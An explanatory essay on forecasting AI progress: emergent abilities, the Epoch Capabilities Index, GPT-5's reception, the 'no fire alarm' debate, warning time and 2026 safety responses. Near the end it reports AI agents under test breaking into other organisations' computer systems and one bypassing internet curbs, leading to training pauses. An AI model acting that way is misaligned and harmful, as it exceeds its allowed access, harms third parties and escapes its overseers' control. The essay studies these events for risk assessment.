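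OpenAI had trained the model further to hold a conversation, which made it much easier to use but probably added little general ability. On Epoch's broad index of AI ability, the GPT-3.5 of March 2022 scores about 119 and a chat version from November 2023 scores about 117, a difference well within the margin of error.

The new users learned something true about what AI could do, but they could easily misjudge how fast it was improving. Someone who had last looked at language models in 2017 and thought all the progress since then had happened in 2022 overestimated the pace fivefold.

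Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* says that GPT-4 was perhaps more significant than ChatGPT to people who followed the field closely, because GPT-3.5 had been useful as a proof of concept and little else. GPT-4 scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5 on Epoch's index, which supports their view.

### Sudden success from gradual improvement

Even someone who pays attention throughout can see a steady trend produce an abrupt result. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. If an AI system gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it will complete the task with probability *p*²⁰. The table shows the chance of success for tasks of this and other lengths.

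| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, a system goes from nearly always failing a 20-step task to completing it four times out of five. Someone who tests it only on whole tasks will see little progress for years and then a great deal. Someone who needs a 100-step task done will still think the system is poor, and the same trend will surprise them later.

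The number of steps in a task that a system completes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. That is about 14 steps at an error rate of 5%, 27 at 2.5%, and 55 at 1.25%. If error rates halve at regular intervals, the task length doubles at the same intervals, which may partly explain why METR's time horizons have grown exponentially.

Real systems can do better or worse than this model predicts. They can find and fix their mistakes, which helps most on long tasks. But Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that language models are more likely to make an error when their context contains their own earlier errors. In that case, long tasks are harder than the table indicates.

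### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about whether such jumps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and gave dozens of examples. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost no simple arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

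Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. In arithmetic, a model usually got credit only if every digit was right, so its score behaved like the 5-step column of the table. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead counted the wrong digits, performance improved gradually with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also chose scoring rules that made ordinary image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly.

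Wei answered that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about, because a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. There is also evidence that some jumps remain under gradual scoring rules. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that models using such rules performed no better than chance on some tasks until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold.

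The dispute matters less to a forecaster than it seems to. A program that works only when every line is correct will start working suddenly, even if the model writing it improved gradually. But a forecaster who had counted the incorrect lines in earlier attempts would have had some warning. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore showed that some surprises were avoidable, but they didn't show that those surprises were imaginary.

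### Predicting performance from scale

OpenAI tried to avoid such a surprise with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted the model's success rate on part of a programming benchmark from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Later studies also had mixed results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2025), Bhagia, Liu, Wettig and colleagues used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones on eight tasks. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results and found that performance followed a predictable line in only 39% of cases, and that small changes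 to an experiment could reverse the trend.

Krajewski and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that a simple formula linked the training budget to accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed.

Because of that condition, even a good formula can fail to predict progress. It predicts what happens when companies scale up existing methods, but much recent progress came from changing the methods. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25% since January. They wrote that improvements like this had come largely without bigger training runs, and attributed them to reasoning models, which learn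 through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

### The hype cycle

Some sceptics expect AI to follow the hype cycle, a model that Jackie Fenn of the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, publicity about a breakthrough raises expectations to a peak. Expectations then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as the technology disappoints people. They recover as users learn what it is good for, and level off when it is in ordinary use. Gartner put generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025.

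Few technologies seem to go through all these stages. In *The Hype Cycle Model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert searched Gartner's own reports for evidence of the cycle and found many inconsistencies. The Economist estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many never recover from the disappointment, and others spread without it.

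Even a technology that follows the curve could improve steadily throughout, because the curve describes expectations, not performance. Between Gartner's peak and trough, the best score on Epoch's index rose by more than 20 points, about three times the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To tell whether people are reacting to progress or publicity, researchers need a measure of progress that does not depend on news coverage. A single benchmark works poorly because models soon approach the maximum score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method.

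Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and a second took the medium test and a hard one, their results on the shared test help place all three tests on the same scale. In its basic form, the model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

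where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the score rises with ability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

The formula gives another reason why steady progress looks sudden. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an *a* of 0.3, a model with an ability of 130 would score 5%, one at 135 would score 18%, and one at 145 would score 82%. If ability rose by 14 points a year, the score would go from 18% to 82% in about nine months.

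The same happens on real benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, two small versions of GPT-5 are about 3 points apart on the index, less than three months of progress at that rate, but one scored 8% on FrontierMath and the other 19%.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, said the plateau had arrived, and Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* says that its writer first called the model a "surprisingly incremental release". In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025), an AI researcher called GPT-5 a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting", though he did not doubt it would be better. Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* reports that more than 4,000 people signed a petition for the return of an earlier model.

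The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that the odds on the betting site Polymarket that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Those odds were a recorded forecast, but they concerned OpenAI's rank among its rivals, not the speed of progress.

GPT-5 nevertheless set a record on the index, with 150 points to the runner-up's 147 among the 136 models tracked at the time, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. A trend line that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 gives 150.07 for GPT-5's release date.

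This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch fitted the line to GPT-5 and later models as well. A fairer check uses only the five reasoning models that had set records before GPT-5, from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3-pro in June 2025. A straight line through their scores reaches about 150.5 on 7 August, so anyone who had extrapolated the index would have expected a model that scored very close to GPT-5.

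The disappointed users were probably comparing GPT-5 with the wrong thing. The change from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been dramatic, so people expected another leap. Understanding AI argues that OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, the reasoning model it had announced a year earlier, which was a much bigger improvement on earlier models. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, said that each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much computation as the last to learn from text, but that GPT-5 had not, contrary to what many people assumed.

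GPT-5 was still a large improvement on GPT-4. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. But users had already seen most of the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in smaller steps.

More frequent releases make the improvement from one model to the next smaller, even when progress speeds up. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but after February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At 14 points a year, the gain over seven weeks is about 2 points. Someone who judges by how impressive each new model is would conclude that progress has slowed.

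Bengio and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which people soon get used to abilities that would have startled them a year earlier. People can therefore overlook rapid progress as easily as they can imagine it, and the sceptics' point about attention applies to both errors.

### Marcus on Claude Mythos

Many people made the opposite judgement nine months later, in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos to its time-horizon chart and the result caused alarm on social media. Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart did not justify the alarm.

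He had several reasons. The chart covered only software tasks, and it counted a model as able to do a task that it failed half the time. Much of the model's improvement might come from tools such as programs that run and check its code, which may help less where answers are hard to verify. He also objected to people extending the curve indefinitely, which he compared to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling it until college. Mythos was also "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, a broader measure.

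The last point is good evidence against a sudden jump in general ability, but weaker evidence against being worried. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months, and at the recent rate of 14 points a year, an equal gain would take only about 20 months. Someone who had never looked at the trend could reasonably become more concerned on learning that Mythos was close to it.

Progress near the trend also counts against Marcus's earlier claim, made at GPT-5's release, that AI had "reached a point of diminishing returns". Ten months later Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored 162.5 on the index, so the record had risen about 15 points a year since GPT-5.

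His warning about reliability has more support. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI. A model can therefore set a record on the index without being able to replace Epoch's employees.

Anthropic also has its own version of the index, which METR used to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That version includes many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The two versions disagree about recent models. The best guess Todd could find for why, given in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more programming and other tasks that a model carries out on its own, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. If so, a model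 could be near trend on one and well above it on the other.

### The faster trend since 2024

Sceptics who appeal to the trend also have to explain why it became steeper. Epoch fitted two connected lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, and the best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of about 1.9-fold (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

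The two lines also fitted better than one even after allowing for their greater flexibility. Epoch puts the likelihood ratio in their favour at 5.7, so someone who had thought a bend and a straight line equally likely should now give the bend about an 85% chance. The data include only 17 record-setting models, so the bend could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checked how well each predicted the later part. On three of four measures, separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models described the data best. Reasoning models began with a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

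The three measures that showed acceleration were the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, based on an unusual programming test called WeirdML, showed none. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may not measure the skills companies have been training models to develop. Epoch also had only a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change.

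This evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, which are suitable for reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress may not have accelerated in law, management or other work where a good answer is hard to recognise.

A deeper objection is that the scale itself may be uneven. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI, compares the ECI to IQ. A rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130, and a 10-point gain on the ECI may likewise represent different gains in capability at different levels. The post adds that researchers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. If equal gains in capability add more points higher on the scale, steady progress could look like acceleration. This could explain a gentle upward curve better than a sharp bend, but 17 data points are too few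 to distinguish the two with confidence.

If the acceleration was real, it helps explain why forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026, such as Cotra's, were too low. It cannot explain the excitement over ChatGPT, which came out before the earliest likely start of the acceleration. People therefore felt very surprised before any known change in the trend, and felt little surprise in August 2025, when progress was nearly twice as fast.

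### Separating progress from publicity

Two checks can help distinguish a reaction to progress from one to publicity. The first is whether the person recorded a forecast before the event. The second is whether the trend changed or only the amount of coverage did. This second check requires knowing when the ability first became available and having a measure that existed before the headlines.

| | The trend changed | Only the publicity changed |
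|---|---|---|
| A recorded forecast was too low | The forecaster missed a change in the pace | The forecaster misjudged the existing pace |
| No recorded forecast | The felt surprise has a real cause, but shows no forecasting error | The felt surprise is probably due to attention |

A forecast can be badly wrong even when the trend doesn't change. Someone who predicts that progress will stop is wrong if it continues, regardless of how much publicity it gets.

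The same event can also belong in different boxes for different people. A newspaper reader who first heard of language models in December 2022 belongs in the bottom right. The researchers who had told Grace that summer that AI was years from writing a good history essay belong in the top row, because they had made a forecast that failed.

Whether surprise reflects attention and hype can also depend on the measure of progress. LEAP's experts had forecast time horizons for the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos came close to that forecast within weeks. Their forecast of progress on software tasks was almost certainly too low, so alarm about that progress had a basis. People who saw Mythos as a sudden leap in general intelligence had no such forecast to cite, and there was no leap on the ECI.

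## Whether faster progress leaves less warning

A forecast that predicts an advance two years too late may be disastrous for people who planned to start preparing next year, but it does little harm to those who have already prepared. Forecasts that underestimate progress therefore add to the danger mainly by affecting when people start preparing and how long they then need.

### How people use up warning time

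A warning helps only if someone notices the sign of danger, enough people agree on what it means, and someone acts early enough for the action to work. Any delay in noticing the sign leaves less time for the other steps.

Suppose an AI model becomes able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Nobody knows this until a researcher tests for it. Officials and company staff may then argue for months about whether the test was realistic. If they decide that sellers of synthetic DNA should screen every order, the risk doesn't fall until a legislature passes the rule and the sellers install the screening.

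Faster AI progress leaves less time to respond to danger, but it doesn't make legislatures act faster. Time horizons allow a rough comparison of the time available with the time needed. The longest horizon METR had measured by February 2026 was about 12 hours. Suppose, using invented figures, that serious danger begins at 160 hours, roughly a month of skilled work, and that people need 18 months to respond: 2 to notice, 6 to agree, 4 to act and 6 for the action to work. Going from 12 hours to 160 takes about 3.7 doublings.

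| Doubling time | Time from 12 hours to 160 | Time left after an 18-month response | Horizon at which the response must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 26 months | 8 months | 27 hours |
| 4 months | 15 months | 3 months too late | 7 hours |
| 89 days | 11 months | 7 months too late | 2.2 hours |

All three doubling times are close to METR's estimates, the first for the whole period since 2019 and the others for recent years.

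The last column shows how much earlier people must react when progress is fast. With a doubling time of seven months, they could wait until AI completed 27-hour tasks. With a doubling time of 89 days, they would have to start when AI completed 2.2-hour tasks, which is about the horizon METR first measured for GPT-5, a model that disappointed many users.

These figures hold only if the trend continues, which it may not. They also rely on the 50% time horizon as a measure of danger. An attacker who can retry may need less than 50% reliability, while an AI system carrying out a long operation alone may need much more.

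The table shows only the effect of speed. Surprise also delays preparation. If everyone had correctly expected a doubling time of 89 days, the time between the 12-hour sign and the danger would still have been 11 months, but people could have started preparing before the sign appeared. A government that expects 26 months and needs 18 can reasonably wait 8 months before starting. If it has only 11, it will have 3 months left when it begins.

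### How doubt brings the deadline forward

People may need to start early even if they think a dangerous capability is probably far away, because they could be wrong about the date. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after ten years from now. A common way to describe the doubt around that median is a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve. Arrival in less than half the median time is then as likely as arrival in more than twice the median time. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

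P(arrival within *t* years) = Φ((ln *t* − ln 10) ÷ *σ*)

where *σ* is the spread, or the standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. For three years, the top of the fraction is ln 3 − ln 10, or −1.20. Dividing by a spread of 0.5 gives −2.41, and 0.8% of the curve lies below that. Dividing by a spread of 1.0 leaves −1.20, and 11% of the curve lies below that.

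| | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 10 years | 10 years |
| Range containing about two-thirds of the probability | 6 to 16 years | 4 to 27 years |
| Chance of arrival within 3 years | 0.8% | 11% |
| Time until the chance of arrival reaches 10% | 5.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Chance of arrival after 33.3 years | 0.8% | 11% |

Someone who wants at least a 90% chance of having safeguards ready in time has 5.3 years to prepare them if the spread is 0.5, but only 2.8 years if it is 1.0. Doubling the spread raises the chance of arrival within three years as much as moving the median from ten years to about five and a half.

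A record of bad forecasts is a good reason to widen the spread of possible arrival times, but it does not show that the capability is near. A wider spread raises the chance of a very late arrival as much as the chance of a very early one, and it moves the average arrival time later, from about 11 years to about 16. A forecaster needs evidence that past forecasts tended to predict arrival too late to justify moving the median earlier.

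Planners still have reason to pay more attention to the early dates. They may have wasted money on safeguards if a capability arrives thirty years late, but they may have no safeguards in place if it arrives seven years early.

### Yudkowsky on the missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that planners can't avoid this uncertainty by waiting for a clear sign, because none will come. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

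Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. His explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person tries to seem calm and takes the others' calm as reassurance.

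Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm solves this problem by creating *common knowledge*: everybody knows about the alarm and knows that everybody else knows. People can then leave without looking foolish. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people find the alarm easier to obey. He expects plenty of signs that AGI is coming, but none that everyone will accept as an alarm.

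Yudkowsky's case is partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If people at the front of a field can be so wrong, he argues, people further back have little chance of seeing a breakthrough coming. They judge how far away it is by how hard it seems with their current tools, and it can seem just as hard two years before it happens as it did fifty years before.

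He chose inventions that arrived soon after someone had doubted them, so the examples cannot show how often doubters are wrong. He acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He claims that such statements sound the same whether an invention is decades away or about to arrive, so they are little help in telling which is true.

One of his readers pointed out that this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 more rolls before every roll, including the one that produces the 1. If breakthroughs work like that, even a perfect forecaster will be surprised by when they happen and will have no warning. AI progress is at least partly different, since measures such as time horizons have risen steadily enough to extrapolate. But nobody has established the level on those measures at which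 serious danger begins.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had a model of progress in mind. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result on that test was then 50 to 60%. A few months later a new system scored up to 70%, which was close to the predicted limit but still below it.

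He expects people to dispute every sign because an impressive result can always mean the task was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, he writes, researchers mostly learned that a machine could play chess well without general methods. He saw more general methods in AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go two decades later, but others could still argue that Go was easier than expected.

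The reaction to Claude Mythos in May 2026 fits Yudkowsky's prediction, since the chart that alarmed many people left Marcus calm. Yudkowsky also predicted that some researchers would believe AGI was near only once an AI seemed intelligent in conversation, by which time it would already be an AGI. This prediction has been less accurate. ChatGPT seemed intelligent to many users in 2022, but years later people were still arguing about whether AGI had arrived and how close it was.

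Yudkowsky advises starting work without waiting for agreement. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spaceship that will reach Earth in thirty years. Nobody sensible would put off all preparation until it was closer. Yudkowsky adds that anyone capable of responding well to a future sign has probably already imagined it and planned a response. He suggests that people who insist on working on AI safety later spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best plan, however bad it is.

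### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who ran the surveys of AI researchers, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious. But she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a ringing alarm added, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

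*Beyond fire alarms* also collects a month of social media posts about people ignoring alarms. A reader replied that some of those alarms may have been drills, which people have less reason to obey. This objection weakens the posts as evidence but doesn't affect the films.

Grace thinks people usually become concerned little by little. For example, one person asks whether the others can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Embarrassment slows this but rarely stops it. She gives the ozone layer as an example. A few scientists worried first, then in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for their theory that certain gases were destroying ozone, and national bans followed. Concern about genetic engineering also began with a few people and led to a conference on its risks at Asilomar in California, although other scientists objected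 until the end. During the covid pandemic, people took drastic precautions without ever agreeing on how much caution was reasonable.

Even an unmistakable warning may not settle what to do. Grace suggests that the bombing of Hiroshima came close to a moment when the whole world could recognise the danger of nuclear weapons. Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

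Grace's examples show that people can act without an alarm, but sometimes they acted slowly. In 1987, eleven years after the Academy's report, governments agreed on a treaty to phase out the ozone-destroying gases. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. The gradual process Grace describes could work as she expects and still finish too late.

She also offers a way to speed it up. Somebody decided in advance how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and what people should do when it rings. A person who writes such a rule long before any fire doesn't look frightened, and the people who follow it don't have to defend their own judgement. Half jokingly, she proposes that alarms should sound in every building when GPT-7 appears and continue until the authorities have checked it. Such a threshold could shorten the argument about what a sign means, because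 people would have had most of it beforehand.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor worry less about the speed of AI development. They published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025 and write a newsletter of the same name. They argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow. A company must turn a model into a useful product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must adapt. In their view, each step gives society a chance to respond, even if AI learns to improve itself.

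On this view, a surprising capability is little evidence of how soon the world will change. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when people found their argument more convincing after the disappointment over GPT-5, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone doubt their argument either.

Early figures on the use of AI support them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation at the World Bank, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He expects its transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

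This is a good reason to expect employment to change slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect misuse to spread slowly. A hospital has to train its staff, protect its patients' records and satisfy its regulators before it relies on a new AI system, whereas a criminal has to do none of this. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

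Their argument about misuse depends on whether new capabilities help attackers more than defenders. They point out that for years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders, who had better access to their own systems, used them to find and repair flaws first. Biological attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to obtain regardless of AI progress.

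According to the essay, the best AI models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restricting access to dangerous models gains little time. They would rather build *resilience*, the ability to withstand and adapt to harm, for example by helping schools and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems.

But the same estimate means that defenders may have only a few months between the first dangerous model and its wide availability. Schools and grid operators cannot repair their systems that quickly unless they have already started. The problem is worse if defenders are slow to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the transition to be smooth, and they describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Their plan and Yudkowsky's both require work to begin before anyone sees a decisive sign, though they differ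 greatly on what that work should be.

### Evidence that could change minds

In a discussion with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra worried that companies might use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so that its effects on everyone else would come late and all at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he expected AI to need experience in real organisations, where data accumulate slowly and mistakes are expensive. An AI system that books travel, for instance, would have to make many bad bookings before it could be trusted. Society would therefore see the failures while they were still small.

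Narayanan said he would change his mind if an AI system used skills from games and simulations to do messy real-world tasks. An agent that could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding would also change his mind, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also have reconsidered if, within a year or two, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that he wanted to use it.

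For cybersecurity, he wanted to see whether attackers gained on defenders as AI improved. The best model he knew of was the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems attacked and defended one another. It ended in 2016, and he regretted that nobody had repeated it.

Cotra then asked about a hypothetical trial in which AI enabled ordinary high-school students to make smallpox. Narayanan first answered that tests should reveal the danger before it got that far. When she asked what to do if the first test came too late, he said he could support some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the ability from attackers, which it would not if models that anyone could download were already as good. Cotra wondered whether governments should therefore restrict such models in advance. Narayanan thought the case too speculative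 to justify the loss of freedom.

He said that without some measurable quantity that rises as the danger approaches, the argument for costly precautions resembles a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. In Russell's version of the analogy, astronomers have already seen the ship. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything yet observed in AI is comparable to that sighting.

Cotra proposed giving outsiders a view inside AI companies to see whether staff were letting AI lead teams, make purchases and handle large sums of money. Narayanan said such a finding would be "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views, and he supported rules to make companies more open. Cotra said she would feel safer if AI needed huge amounts of data for each job, because serious harms would then appear first in milder forms.

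In a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she did not expect benchmarks to give warning, because models reach the top score long before they become dangerous and researchers then write a harder test. She preferred to track how many of a company's code changes were both written and reviewed by AI. She thought that a company making discoveries faster would be a very clear signal, but a very late one. She also wanted companies to publish their best internal results every three months, so that a powerful model could not stay hidden until its release.

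She wanted this information to be public because a few officials could not sound an alarm by themselves. She compared this to the 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, which led to weeks of public argument before Biden left the race. She said it would be especially powerful if a well-known sceptic like Narayanan examined the evidence and changed his mind.

Cotra thought the world might then have about 12 months before AI became uncontrollably powerful. She hoped people would use that time to apply AI to defence, such as finding and repairing software flaws. This could shorten some stages of a response, but not all. She said that stockpiling protective equipment takes so long that it should start well before the alarm.

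METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic were close to the inspection she and Narayanan had discussed, but sceptics outside the company can't examine much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

### Warnings and responses in 2026

OpenAI's safety framework is a version of the alarm that Grace described. It defines levels of dangerous capability in advance. A High model could make existing ways of doing severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which OpenAI released on 5 February. The company named its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

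The gap was just under seven months. In the invented example, people needed eight months just to notice a sign and agree on what it meant. But this is a single interval between two labels that one company defined and applied, and nobody knows how far apart the levels are. OpenAI also applied the High label as a precaution, so the model may not have reached that level, in which case the true gap could have been shorter.

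The advance rule did lead to a quick response. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). A company can restrict access to its own model within days, but the protection lasts only until someone else offers a similar model without the restriction, which Kapoor and Narayanan would expect within months.

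A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. METR's time-horizon tests stopped giving precise readings for the best models in May, just as those models were improving quickly. OpenAI had a similar problem in August, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A company that waits for proof may use most of its warning time on more tests. It can save that time by acting as if the model has crossed the threshold when it can't rule that out, though this will cause some false alarms.

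During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until the 28th, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models within five days, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

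These responses fit Narayanan's expectation that smaller harms will come before larger ones, and Grace's that people will react to them. They also show that companies can act before there is a warning sign everyone accepts. But the companies were responding to incidents that their tests and forecasts had failed to prevent, and some incidents took a long time to become public. The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). At the recent pace, AI's time horizon could have doubled between April and the disclosure. Incidents also give useful warning only if the first serious one is small enough to survive.

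Legislation moves more slowly than company policy. New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to be more open about safety, takes effect in January 2027. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those rules were not mainly about catastrophes, and some laws on the most capable models, including California's SB 53, already apply. Still, the first new European date is 16 months after the postponement took effect. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow from 12 hours to 192 hours in that time.

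## Whether capability surprises raise the risk of catastrophe

Less warning raises the risk of catastrophe only if the new abilities help a person or an AI system do serious harm. Biology offers the most direct test, because forecasters have recorded both what they expected AI to do in that field and how much danger they thought would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two such studies. In one, AI passed an alarming test years before most experts expected, but in the other, it helped beginners in a laboratory much less than forecasters had predicted.

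### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

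The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in experiments. If these risks stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released since November 2022 and found that the best score on the text-only part of the test had risen more than fourfold. It also found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists.

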